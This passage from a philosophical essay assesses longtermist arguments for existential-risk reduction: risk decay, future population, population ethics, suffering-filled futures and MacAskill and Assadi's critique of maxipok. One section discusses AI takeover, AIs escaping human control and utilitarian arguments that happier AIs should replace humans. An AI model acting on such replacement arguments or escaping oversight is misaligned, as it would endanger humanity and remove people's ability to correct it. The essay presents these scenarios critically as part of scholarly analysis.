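When the total risk, r, is 1%, adding the other risks makes almost no difference to the value of a permanent cut, but this is a coincidence of the inputs. A small permanent cut of f gains about f/r² centuries, which is 10,000f when r is 1%, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of a million years is also 10,000 centuries. When r is 20%, the same cut gains only 25f centuries, so each century gained costs about 400 times as much as at 1%.

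How long the reduction in risk lasts matters at least as much. If it lasts only for this century, biosecurity beats the $100 benchmark in only one case, where the total risk is 1% and the first method is right. Greaves and MacAskill drop that method because Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves regard it as flawed.

This is a serious problem for one broad and expensive programme, but not for biosecurity in general. A project that cut the same risk by 1% for $250 million would cost a thousandth as much per year of life, which would be good value in most of the table's cases. New rules for laboratories might remain in force for several centuries, in which case the cost per year of life would fall between the permanent and the one-century figures.

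### Is humanity living through a time of perils?

The case that reducing the risk does an astronomical amount of good still holds if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. This is the time of perils hypothesis, whose name goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, getting through the next few centuries would secure most of a very long future.

Suppose that the risk is 20% a century for five centuries, counting this one, and 1 in 100,000 a century after that. Someone who survives this century has a 0.8^4 = 41% chance of getting through the other four, and humanity can then expect to last about another 100,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19.8% is therefore worth roughly

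0.002 × 0.41 × 100,000 ≈ 82 centuries

compared with 0.01 if the risk stays at 20%. The same small cut is worth about 8,000 times as much, and all of the difference comes from assumptions about what other people will do later.

The answer depends heavily on how long the perilous period lasts and how far the risk falls afterward. The table shows the gain, measured in centuries, from the same cut in risk, again counting this century as the first perilous one.

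| Length of the perils | Risk then falls to 1 in 100 | Risk then falls to 1 in 1,000 | Risk then falls to 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 centuries | 0.09 | 0.8 | 82 |
| 20 centuries | 0.013 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

So it isn't enough for the future to be safer than the present. Even if risk fell from 20% to 1% per century within five centuries, reducing this century's risk would be only about nine times as valuable as it is under constant risk. If the high risk lasted for 50 centuries, humanity would almost certainly not survive that long, so the later safety would add very little value.

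There is some reason to expect the risk to fall a lot. *Homo sapiens* has existed for over 200,000 years, and one estimate based on this record is that we could expect to survive at least another 87,000 years if we faced only natural dangers. That means a natural risk of at most about 0.1% a century. If the present risk is anywhere near 20%, nearly all of it comes from recent human inventions, which people might learn to control. Settling other planets would also protect humanity from disasters that destroy only one planet. A world government or an advanced AI system might keep dangerous technology in check permanently, since whatever would make an AI-run dictatorship last would also protect a better regime.

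None of this shows that the risk will fall by a factor of 20,000. Space settlement helps most against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are already a tiny part of the total risk. It would probably help much less against a hostile AI, which could travel between planets as easily as people could. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) adds that nobody 200 years ago could have imagined the risks that worry people most today, such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens. Our inability to imagine what might destroy an interstellar civilisation is therefore weak evidence that nothing will. On the whole, technology seems to have raised the risk over the past century, and people who expect it to lower the risk from now on need to explain why the trend will reverse.

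Thorstad's other worry is political. Each generation would bear the full burden of its own precautions, while most of the benefit would go to people not yet born, and no generation can punish a later one for carelessness. Even a few careless generations could greatly raise the average risk. If this generation runs a 10% risk, the next 100,000 would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million. A permanent technical or institutional fix would avoid this problem, because later generations wouldn't have to keep choosing to be careful. Without one, it is difficult to see how the risk could stay so low for millions of years.

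The hypothesis therefore seems quite possible but far from established. Even a small credence in it, though, greatly raises the expected value of reducing the risk. Someone who gives a 1% chance to the five-century version above, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the cut from 20% to 19.8% at 0.01 × 82 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.83 centuries, more than 80 times its value under constant risk alone. The hypothesis contributes most of the expected value unless its probability is below about 1 in 8,000, and the arguments against a time of perils don't come close to justifying that much confidence that it is false.

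### How many people will there actually be?

Estimates of future lives usually start from how many people the Earth, or the galaxy, could support. Thorstad objects that this doesn't tell us how many people will exist. For most of history, food and other resources limited the population, so it tended to grow towards the maximum. In rich countries today, people could afford larger families than they choose to have. Worldwide, women had an average of over five children in 1965 and now have about 2.3, and in many countries the rate is well below the roughly two needed to keep the population steady. Most demographers expect world population to peak by 2100, at no more than 11 or 12 billion, and then to shrink.

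The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the global fertility rate settles at 1.66 children per woman and never recovers, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without any catastrophe. That is over 3,000 times fewer than 10^14, and it reduces the AI estimate from 100 lives per $100 to between 0.02 and 0.03, about the same as bednets. At 1.8 children per woman, the total is still only about 30 billion.

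Some people expect fertility to recover because groups that have many children will make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, that children only partly inherit their parents' preferences about family size, and that the process would take centuries. He also doubts that technology will make people want more children, because washing machines, fertility treatment and shorter working hours haven't done so.

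These are good reasons not to assume that humanity will fill every habitable place, but weaker reasons to think that the expected number of future people is 30 billion. A two-thousand-year projection holds only if no culture, policy or technology ever pushes fertility back above replacement, and nobody knows enough about societies that far ahead to be confident of this. If there is even a 1% chance that population recovers and the future holds 10^14 lives, the expected number is at least 10^12, and AI work is again much more cost-effective than bednets. Digital minds could raise the expected number even more, because their makers could copy them at will. Low fertility also suggests a rival priority. If only 30 billion more people are likely to exist by default, persuading or helping people to have more children might add more lives than preventing extinction would.

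Alexandrie and Eden (2025) challenge the assumption that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction. They grant that all future lives count equally and ask whether standard economic models support this assumption. Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars also depends on it. Their chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, appears in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

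A war that killed half of the world's people and destroyed half of its buildings and machines would leave each survivor with as much capital as before. Wages would be unchanged, and in these models people would then have the same number of children as they would have had without the war. The population would therefore be half as large as it would otherwise have been in every later century, so preventing the war is worth half as much as preventing extinction with the same probability. If governments already spend their money so that an extra dollar saves as many present lives whether it goes towards preventing the war or preventing extinction, that dollar also does as much for the far future either way.

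Population does recover after a catastrophe in a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the number of people and survivors have more children because each has more land. But permanently increasing the supply of resources in this model also raises the population permanently, so preventing extinction is again not the only way to have a lasting effect on population size.

Alexandrie and Eden also construct an intervention to show how large such effects could be. Saving a life with bednets costs about $5,000, and providing that person with an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. On their assumptions, this makes the world permanently larger by one part in 8 billion. If the future would otherwise contain 10^24 lives, $100 spent this way adds about 2.75 × 10^11 lives. That is over a thousand times the pandemic estimate and about a quarter of the AI estimate.

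They don't recommend acting on this number, which depends on an economic model of fertility holding for as long as civilisation lasts. It is hard to believe that one family's savings would still be affecting the population of other galaxies in a billion years. But the example shows that events other than extinction could also have lasting effects, so people who give priority to preventing extinction over smaller disasters need some argument that humanity would recover from those.

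### What if later events cancel the effect?

The online essay *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* extends the worry about washing out to work on extinction. When people can measure an intervention's effects accurately, as in global health, those effects last for years or decades, so perhaps the effects of work on extinction fade in a similar way. The analogy is loose, because extinct species don't come back. And even if the benefits of survival lasted for only 1,000 years, with 10 billion lives a century and no other catastrophes, 10^11 lives would be at stake, and the AI estimate would be 0.1 lives per $100, four times as good as bednets.

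Tarsney models the fading directly. He imagines a philanthropist with $1 million who can either fund global health or reduce the risk that civilisation ends in the next thousand years. Suppose that the second grant succeeds. Its benefits continue until something happens after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived those thousand years. This could be a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation anyway. It could also be something good, such as the evolution of another intelligent species that would have taken our place. Tarsney calls both kinds "exogenous nullifying events". If they occur at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has occurred after t years is e^(−rt), and the expected value of the grant is

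EV = p × ∫ V(t) · e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the grant raises the chance of surviving the first thousand years, and V(t) is the value of having a civilisation t years after that.

In one version of the model, humanity stays on Earth and V(t) is constant. In the other, people spread through space in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. The factor e^(−rt) eventually outweighs this growth, but if r is small, the total can become enormous first. In this version, dividing r by ten multiplies the value of the grant by up to 10,000.

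Tarsney chooses a deliberately pessimistic value for p. He supposes that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for a thousand years, the chance of success would rise by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or 2 × 10^-12 of the total, so p is 2 × 10^-14. In the published 2023 version of the paper, the health grant provides 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to one year of life in full health. If humanity settles space, the survival grant does more good as long as r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. If humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion quality-adjusted life years annually, r has to be below about 1 in 80 million a year. That is very demanding, since another intelligent species might well evolve more often than that.

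Thorstad thinks the space version is also too generous. Settlers with a whole new planet have little reason to leave, so he supposes they spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on about five light years. The threshold for r then falls to about 0.0000145 a year, or 0.145% a century.

Tarsney replies to such worries that nobody knows the true values, and that it is a mistake to pick a single best guess for each. Suppose that humanity will settle space as in his model, and that r is probably far too high for the survival grant to beat the health grant, but that there is one chance in a thousand that r is a tenth of the threshold. That chance alone makes the survival grant about ten times as valuable as the health grant. Uncertainty about r also makes the effective risk fall over time, because each century that civilisation survives is evidence that the true rate is low. So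 part of what the time of perils hypothesis claims follows from uncertainty about r.

This reply works within the expected value framework, but much of the value comes from unlikely possibilities. In his 2020 draft, Tarsney assigns a probability of one in a thousand to space settlement, one in a thousand to a very low r, one in a hundred to much faster travel, and one in a million to a civilisation that runs vast numbers of digital minds around each star. Together these possibilities favour the survival grant by many powers of ten. If they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 10^-14, and the grant itself has only a 2 × 10^-14 chance of making a difference. Tarsney thinks this should make people uneasy.

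Thorstad draws a less encouraging lesson from the same uncertainty. If well-known estimates overlooked three considerations that each change the result by a factor of ten or more, they have probably overlooked others, and nobody knows whether those would raise or lower the estimates.

The case doesn't always depend on such remote possibilities. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI imply that $1 million reduces existential risk by about 10^-8, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's value for p. In the Earthbound version of his model, that figure means the survival grant does more good than global health as long as r stays below about 0.6% a year. This is close to the most pessimistic estimate of present risk that Tarsney found in the academic literature, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% chance that humanity won't survive the century. So if $1 million reduces risk by that much, the grant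 does more good even if the world stays dangerous and humanity never settles space. If it reduces risk only as much as Tarsney assumes, the case for the grant depends on space settlement or something equally speculative. There is very little evidence about which figure is more accurate.

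## Is it bad if future people never exist?

The estimates for AI, asteroids and pandemics all count a life that never begins as a life lost. If humanity died out this year, 8 billion people would die and, on the cautious forecast, another 10^14 would never be born. The second number is 12,500 times the first, so nearly all the value in the argument comes from people who may never exist. If their absence is no loss, $100 spent on AI risk does as much good as saving 0.008 lives, not 100, which is about a third of what bednets achieve. (The deaths of present people might still justify a lot of spending if the risk is well above 0.1%, but that is a different argument.)

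Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, including whether it is a loss if future people never exist.

### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, whoever has it. Each life gets a number for how well it goes overall, with zero for a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The value of an outcome is the sum of these numbers, so an extra life at 50 adds 50 whether the world already holds ten people or 10^20. This is why defenders of the argument can multiply a small cut in risk by the number of future lives.

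The total view also implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that however good the lives in one world are, a world with enough people whose lives are barely worth living is better. Parfit imagined the people in the second world as never suffering but having nothing except "muzak and potatoes". Ten billion people with superb lives, at 100 each, have a total welfare of 10^12. Ten trillion people with lives barely worth living, at 0.2 each, have a total of 2 × 10^12, so the total view ranks their world higher.

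Many philosophers think this is reason enough to reject the total view. But some trade-off between the number of people and their quality of life is hard to avoid. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of the online textbook utilitarianism.net, compares our world of 8 billion people with a world of one person who is slightly better off than our average. Almost everyone agrees that our world is better. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point to formal proofs that no theory can avoid the repugnant conclusion without giving up some other plausible principle.

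Theories that avoid the repugnant conclusion can still support preventing extinction. Critical-level theories, for example, subtract some positive level from each person's well-being before adding it up. If that level is 10, a life at 0.2 counts as −9.8, so the repugnant conclusion's huge population of such lives is worse than no population at all. A life at 50 still counts as 40, so if future lives are that good, extinction would lose 80% as much value as on the total view. The critical level matters more if future lives are mediocre. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) discusses an example from the economist Robin Hanson, who imagines an economy that runs on copies of human minds, many of which exist for only minutes or hours to do a single task. Even if each copy's short life is pleasant, it probably falls below the critical level,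 so a future full of such lives would be a moral disaster on these theories.

The average view, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, supports the argument less well because, past a certain point, a larger future adds almost nothing. If 100 billion past people had lives averaging 20, then 10^14 future people at 50 would raise the average over all of history to 49.97, and 10^24 would raise it to 50. But the average view has few defenders, partly because it can count adding miserable lives as an improvement. Parfit imagines a case in which most people have lives much worse than nothing and their children would suffer slightly less than they do, so having the children would raise the average.

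### Is creating happy people neutral?

Many people reject the total view for a simpler reason. If a couple could have a happy child and decide not to, nobody seems to have lost anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. Person-affecting views develop this thought. They hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people is not in itself bad.

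Most people who find it attractive to think that adding a good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse still think that adding a miserable life makes it worse. If a couple know that any child of theirs would live briefly and in agony, they seem to have a strong reason not to have one. The combination of these two judgments is called the procreation asymmetry.

Suppose that, if humanity survives, the future will hold 10^14 good lives and 10^12 miserable ones. The table shows how the effects of extinction count under each view.

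| View | 8 billion people die | 10^14 good lives never begin | 10^12 miserable lives never begin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total view | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Critical-level view | Bad | Bad if the lives are above the critical level | Good |
| Strict person-affecting view | Bad | Neutral | Neutral |
| Procreation asymmetry | Bad | Neutral | Good |

In the last row, extinction prevents 125 miserable lives for every death it causes, and the good lives it prevents don't count against it. The philosopher Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that the asymmetry therefore favours letting humanity die out, even if nearly everyone in the future would be happy.

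Mogensen thinks this argument fails. (He abridged this part of his paper as "Would a World Without Us Be Worse?", a chapter in the 2025 volume *Essays on Longtermism*.) Holtug assumes that a bad change and a neutral change always add up to a bad change, as simple arithmetic would suggest. Anyone who thinks extra good lives are neutral has to deny this, for reasons the philosopher John Broome worked out.

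### Can neutrality rank outcomes consistently?

In the next table, Afryea exists whatever happens and Beom-seok may or may not. The numbers are their lifetime well-being.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 1 |

If "neutral" means "equally good", then A is exactly as good as both B and C, so B and C are equally good. But C is better than B, because it is better for Beom-seok and worse for nobody. "Neutral" therefore has to mean that A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Philosophers call such outcomes incommensurable. For example, careers in law and music might be incommensurable for someone, in which case a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't make it the better career.

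This removes the contradiction, but it has odd results. E is better than D, because it has more total well-being and no inequality. D is not worse than A, because it only adds a good life. If E were worse than A, then D would be too, so E is not worse than A. Yet the only differences between A and E are that in E Afryea loses something and Beom-seok exists. If his existence is neutral, her loss should make E worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it cancels out bad things.

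Greedy neutrality also cancels out good things. B is better than F but not better than A, so F can't be better than A, even though Afryea gains and Beom-seok has a life worth living.

Greediness protects the asymmetry from Holtug's argument, because good lives can neutralise the miserable ones that come with them. But it also makes it hard to say that extinction is bad for any other reason. Katie Steele, who wrote the chapter "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives" in the same 2025 volume, uses this point against the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who argued that if neutrality is right, the case for longtermism rests on a mathematical mistake, and we should care about how well people fare rather than how many good lives there are. In *Neutrality about creating good lives*, Steele (2022) replies that if neutrality is unlimited, even world peace may not be better than extinction.

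To see how this happens, suppose that extinction would deprive each of the 8 billion people alive today of 40 units of well-being, or 3.2 × 10^11 in total, and that peace would lead to 10^14 good future lives. Now imagine a variant of peace in which today's people fare as badly as they would in extinction, but each later person is better off by 0.004 units, or 4 × 10^11 in total. If we compare populations of the same size by their total well-being, the variant is better than peace. But the variant differs from extinction only by adding good lives, so it isn't better than extinction. On this version, then, peace isn't better than extinction either, even though Setiya wanted the deaths of present people to matter more in the comparison.

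Some defenders of neutrality, including Wlodek Rabinowicz, Johann Frick and Jacob Nebel, reply that a bad thing plus a neutral thing need not be bad. They find this easier to accept than giving up neutrality. Frick also explains why neutrality might be true by comparing happiness to promises. People have a reason to keep any promise they make, but no reason to make more promises just so that they can keep them. Likewise, we may have reasons to make people happy if they exist, without having any reason to create them.

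More recently, Frick has suggested that how good an outcome is can depend on which alternatives are available. This would let him say that E is worse than A after all. Mogensen objects that outcomes can also come about naturally, with nobody choosing between them, and that it is hard to see why the ranking should be different in that case.

Another option is to limit the range of neutral lives. Lives with wellbeing between 0 and 20, say, could be neutral, while better lives make the world better. This makes neutrality less greedy, but future lives at 50 would then add value, and extinction would again be an enormous loss. To block the argument for preventing extinction, the neutral range needs to have no upper limit, or one above the wellbeing of most future lives. But with a range that wide, it is hard to rank peace above extinction. Neutrality is therefore much harder to defend than it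 first appears, though the total view also has a problem in the repugnant conclusion.

### What about people who will exist anyway?

Greaves and MacAskill adopt the total view only as a working assumption, and argue that strong longtermism survives under other population theories. Some present acts affect how well future people live, but not whether there are any. Suppose that 10^14 people will live after us whatever we do, either in freedom, with 50 units of well-being each, or under a permanent dictatorship, with 10 each. Preventing the dictatorship would add 4 × 10^15 units of well-being, and one can value that gain without thinking that it is good to create happy people.

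This holds on most views, but not all. Present choices also affect who is born, so on a strict person-affecting view the dictatorship may not be worse for anyone (the non-identity problem).

Differences in population size also cause trouble for unlimited neutrality. If the dictatorship would have 10% fewer people, then freedom both improves 9 × 10^13 lives and adds 10^13 new ones. In a third possible world, the shared 9 × 10^13 people stay at 10 while the extra 10^13 people have lives at just over 410. On unlimited neutrality, this world isn't better than the dictatorship, because it only adds good lives. But it has slightly more total well-being than the free world, so the free world isn't better than the dictatorship either. Broome made a similar point about climate change, which will probably change the size of the population. A greedy neutrality could then cancel out all the harm climate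 change does.

I doubt this defends ordinary priorities, since it implies that nearly every large-scale policy is neither better nor worse than its alternatives.

In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson generalises the problem by proving that anyone who would reject longtermism whatever the facts turned out to be must accept severe theoretical drawbacks. He suspects that these are worse than the drawbacks of accepting longtermism. Both he and Steele think critics would do better to dispute the empirical claims.

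Even where the reply succeeds, it supports a narrower conclusion than the original argument. Someone who is neutral about extra lives has a strong reason to prevent a permanent dictatorship, but no reason to deflect an asteroid for the sake of the 10^14 people who would never be born if it struck.

### What if the future holds more suffering than happiness?

On the total view, survival is good only if future well-being is positive overall. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a good future worth 1 and a 20% chance of a bad one. If the bad future is worth −3, the expected value of survival is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If it is worth −4, the expected value is zero, and if it is worth −5, preventing extinction does more harm than good in expectation.

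A fall from 1 to 0.2 makes little difference to the argument. The AI estimate for 10^14 future lives would drop from 100 lives per $100 to 20, which is still 800 times as good as bednets. A negative value would matter far more, because the size of the future would then count against saving it. A 2021 New Statesman essay suggests that future suffering could be so vast that it isn't obvious whether we should deflect an asteroid heading for Earth.

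The evidence about people is fairly encouraging. In one international survey that Mogensen cites, about 84% of respondents said they were very happy or quite happy, though such reports may be exaggerated. The evidence about animals is much worse. American farms produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, and many people who have studied these birds think their lives are not worth living. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk disagree, citing the birds' ample food and low mortality before slaughter. In a *Summary thread* for the 2025 volume, Walter Veit's co-author on one chapter writes that humans kill more animals each year than the number of humans who have ever lived. If people treat digital minds as they now treat chickens, total wellbeing could easily be negative.

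Some theories of value also give suffering more weight than happiness. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so for them a life at −50 is worse than a life at 50 is good. Negative utilitarians count only suffering, and in 1958 R. N. Smart objected that they would have to welcome a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Few philosophers now accept negative utilitarianism, but on some less extreme views, no amount of happiness can make up for enough intense suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering, replying to Mogensen, argues that such a view need not make extinction desirable, because one can combine it with other principles about value. It adds that extinction might not be bad if it happened because people chose not to have children.

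Smart's objection leaves out animals, as do many arguments for extinction. An engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably spare most other species, and wild animals could keep suffering for about a billion more years. Human extinction would end factory farming, but it would also remove the only species that might one day reduce suffering in the wild. If humans survive, however, they might spread animal suffering by taking farms and wildlife to other planets.

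If humanity survives and people discover that the future is going to be terrible, they can try to improve it or, at worst, stop having children, whereas extinction can't be undone. This is a good reason for caution, but it applies only if the people in charge would notice the suffering and care about it. In a permanent dictatorship they might do neither, so a pessimist has more reason to work on who controls the future than on whether humanity survives.

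Mogensen takes the arguments for extinction seriously, but in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi and Wiblin he concluded that we should remain committed to humanity's survival. On present evidence, the expected value of survival seems more likely to be positive than negative, but that judgment is shaky. It depends heavily on how future people would treat animals and digital minds, and nobody has much evidence about either.

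### Could happier AIs replace us?

The total view gives humans no special place. If AIs can have well-being, and the same resources would support more of it in AIs than in humans, a world without humans could be better on this view. Hendrycks (2026) argues in *Suicidal Compassion* that this makes utilitarianism dangerous in the hands of people who build AI. *Eigenism* (2026) similarly argues that digital minds may take fewer resources to run than people and be easier to copy and keep happy, so a utilitarian should want them to take our place.

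In Newberry's scenarios, a settled Milky Way would hold 10^36 lives without digital minds and 10^45 with them, so reserving the galaxy for biological humans would mean forgoing about a billion digital lives for each human one. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones, so their case for protecting humanity's future is not specific to *Homo sapiens*.

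*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses a passage in *Superintelligence* (2014) where Bostrom considers this problem. If pleasure is the only good, a superintelligence that maximised it might destroy us to use our matter more efficiently. Bostrom suggests leaving humans one galaxy as a compromise. With billions of galaxies within reach, this would give up less than a billionth of the total. A strict maximiser would still refuse, because even that share could hold 10^45 lives.

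Hendrycks worries more about cases where no such compromise is available. He imagines that the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians who think this would sacrifice too much AI well-being might then release AIs capable of taking control, accepting some risk of human extinction. He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior. He wants the government to block utilitarian influence inside AI companies.

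Hendrycks is right about what the total view implies if AIs would be happier and there were no other way to get the benefit. His evidence about actual people is weaker. Critch's figure is one researcher's estimate, and Hendrycks acknowledges that perhaps none of the utilitarians he names would endorse extinction. He also quotes Tom Davidson of Forethought, who said that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but notes that Davidson was comparing AI control with rule by a single human, not with democracy.

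Utilitarians today also have strong practical reasons to keep humans alive and able to correct mistakes. An AI that escapes human control will pursue whatever goals it has, and there is no particular reason to expect those goals to include anyone's happiness, even its own. Nobody knows whether AIs can be happy. If they can't, replacing humanity with them would permanently lose everything of value. Waiting a few centuries to find out would lose very little by comparison, as Bostrom's argument about delay shows.

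But these replies depend on our present ignorance. If people learned that certain AIs had wonderful lives, and that humans were using resources the AIs could use better, the total view would favour replacing humans with them. A utilitarian could accept this and say that our discomfort is a bias towards our own kind, like slave owners' bias towards theirs. Other consequentialists could change their axiology, the way they rank outcomes. Mogensen sees no reason in principle why a ranking can't give weight to the survival of valuable things that already exist, including humanity. But that weight would have to be enormous to outweigh 10^45 happy lives.

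Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory that weights each individual's concern for others by how closely connected they are. This makes it much easier to oppose replacement, since most people have closer connections to other humans than to a vast population of unfamiliar AIs. It also seems to allow people to care less about foreigners and distant generations. If concern fades quickly enough with distance, most of the astronomical value of preventing extinction disappears.

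The possibility of good successors matters more for AI than for other risks. If an asteroid strike or a pandemic killed everyone, there might be no civilisation for millions of years, if ever. After an AI takeover, there could still be a civilisation run by AIs, and on the total view the size of the loss depends on how well their lives would go. If there were a 50% chance that they would create as much value as humanity would have, and otherwise none, preventing a takeover would be worth half as much in expectation as preventing the loss of the whole future. That is a small difference compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate.

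## Is preventing catastrophe better than improving a future that survives?

A consequentialist can accept that the far future matters most and still doubt that existential risk should come first. If humanity will probably survive but its descendants will probably make poor use of what they inherit, making that future somewhat better might do as much good as making survival slightly more likely. Bostrom's maxipok rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, gives no weight to such improvements. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026 by the research non-profit Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi argue that even people who care impartially about the far future should reject the rule.

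### When is maxipok wrong?

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action x with a baseline action b, in which the agent simply wastes the time or money. They measure value from the level of an existential catastrophe, which therefore counts as zero. P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the agent does x, and K_x is the expected value of the future if the agent does x and no catastrophe happens. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. The gain from doing x is P_x K_x − P_b K_b, which splits into two parts:

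(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first part, the action's existential impact, comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second, its trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the first.

Suppose terrorists will soon have bioweapons that could kill everyone, creating a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% worse at all later times. If a surviving future without the government is worth 1, then P_b = 0.99, K_b = 1, P_x = 1 and K_x = 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. Forming the government therefore lowers expected value by 0.04, or 4% of the value of a surviving future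 without it, but someone following maxipok would form it anyway.

The example assumes that the danger will pass. If terrorists posed the same 1% risk in every later century, humanity could expect to last only about another 99 centuries without the government, and a 5% loss would be small compared with the benefit of permanent safety. But preventing catastrophe can clearly conflict with improving a future that survives.

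Maxipok would still be a good guide if trajectory impact were nearly always tiny. MacAskill and Assadi think this follows, with fairly uncontroversial assumptions, from a claim they call Dichotomy, which says that whatever people do, the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or close to a very high value. All the good futures would then be about equally good, so K_x and K_b would hardly differ and a lasting 5% loss would be almost impossible. An action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact, for example, would also have at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously.

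### Are most futures either near-worthless or near-best?

Bostrom suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would move towards the best possible path over time. If so, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible might go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi replied with the case of an immortal dictator who controls the world. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing any arguments that could change his mind.

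One argument for convergence is that people soon run out of things to buy for themselves. Suppose someone's utility is U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral aims. If f flattens out while g keeps rising roughly linearly, someone with even a weak wish to do good will spend almost everything on it once they are rich enough. But some selfish desires don't flatten out, such as a desire to collect star systems. If many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People may also have mistaken moral aims, such as filling a galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

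A contributor to Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written online discussion, was more hopeful. They argued that factory farming persists partly because ending it requires some sacrifice, and that people will probably come to see it as terrible once almost nobody eats animals. This is plausible, but people would find it much easier to agree to stop a cruelty that no longer benefits anyone than to agree on what to do with a galaxy.

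Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit, and most decent futures would come close to it. A total utilitarian could hold that the value of an outcome is f(total well-being), where f always rises but never passes that limit. This fits common sense fairly well. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a society with a hundred billion people alive at any time, free, peaceful and wonderfully happy. They find it intuitive that no other future could be so good that these people should give up their own for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

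However, if the ceiling is too high, many surviving futures will fall well short of it, and if it is too low, the world is already close to it and survival adds little. A ceiling also makes the value of saving humanity depend on how many happy people have lived elsewhere, which Beckstead's asteroid story was meant to rule out. And if there are vast alien populations, humans can change the total only slightly. The curve is almost straight over such a small change, so the ceiling makes little difference to which acts are best.

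Bad futures are a bigger problem. Making a wonderful society ten times larger may not make it anything like ten times better, but a hell ten times larger does seem many times worse. Suppose someone could replace a hellish future with a gamble between a hell ten times as large and a painless end to civilisation. MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that the larger hell is ten times as bad, in which case the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. (The paper prints this condition as below 10%, which is backwards.)

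If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, bad futures can differ enormously in value, so they don't form a cluster. About 10^22 star systems are within reach. If one happy solar system is nearly as good as a future can be, but suffering adds up without limit, even a chance slightly above 1 in 10^22 that someone fills all those systems with suffering would make the expected value of survival negative. Someone who held this view might have to promote extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

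The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is far better than almost any other. If pleasure is the only good, for example, the best use might be whatever computer hardware produces the most pleasure per joule. MacAskill and Assadi ask, roughly, whether the best uses would produce over a thousand times as much value per unit of resources as the average of the other positive uses people are likely to choose. If so, a future is worth close to nothing unless people find the best use and devote themselves to it.

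The evidence on how much better the best experiences can be is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived intensity of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure does the same. Most people would probably also prefer ten years as good as their best moments to three days of the best possible experience followed by ten years of little value. Since three days is about a thousandth of ten years, this suggests the best possible experience is not a thousand times better than those moments.

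But people may be unable to imagine joy as intense as their worst pain. An animal can lose its life in minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, so evolution was more likely to give animals intense pain than intense joy. Other kinds of minds might have joys as intense as our worst pains. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic, which seems right.

Even if the best uses of space are a thousand times better than others, different groups may divide space up and use it differently. If people who pursue the best use get 30% of the galaxies, the future will be worth about 30% of the best possible, and any other share is possible too. Raising that share from 30% to 31% would be an enormous gain, even though it wouldn't prevent anything like an existential catastrophe. This argument is strongest if there are a few large groups. With millions of independent groups, the differences would tend to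 average out, and it would be hard for anyone now to change the average.

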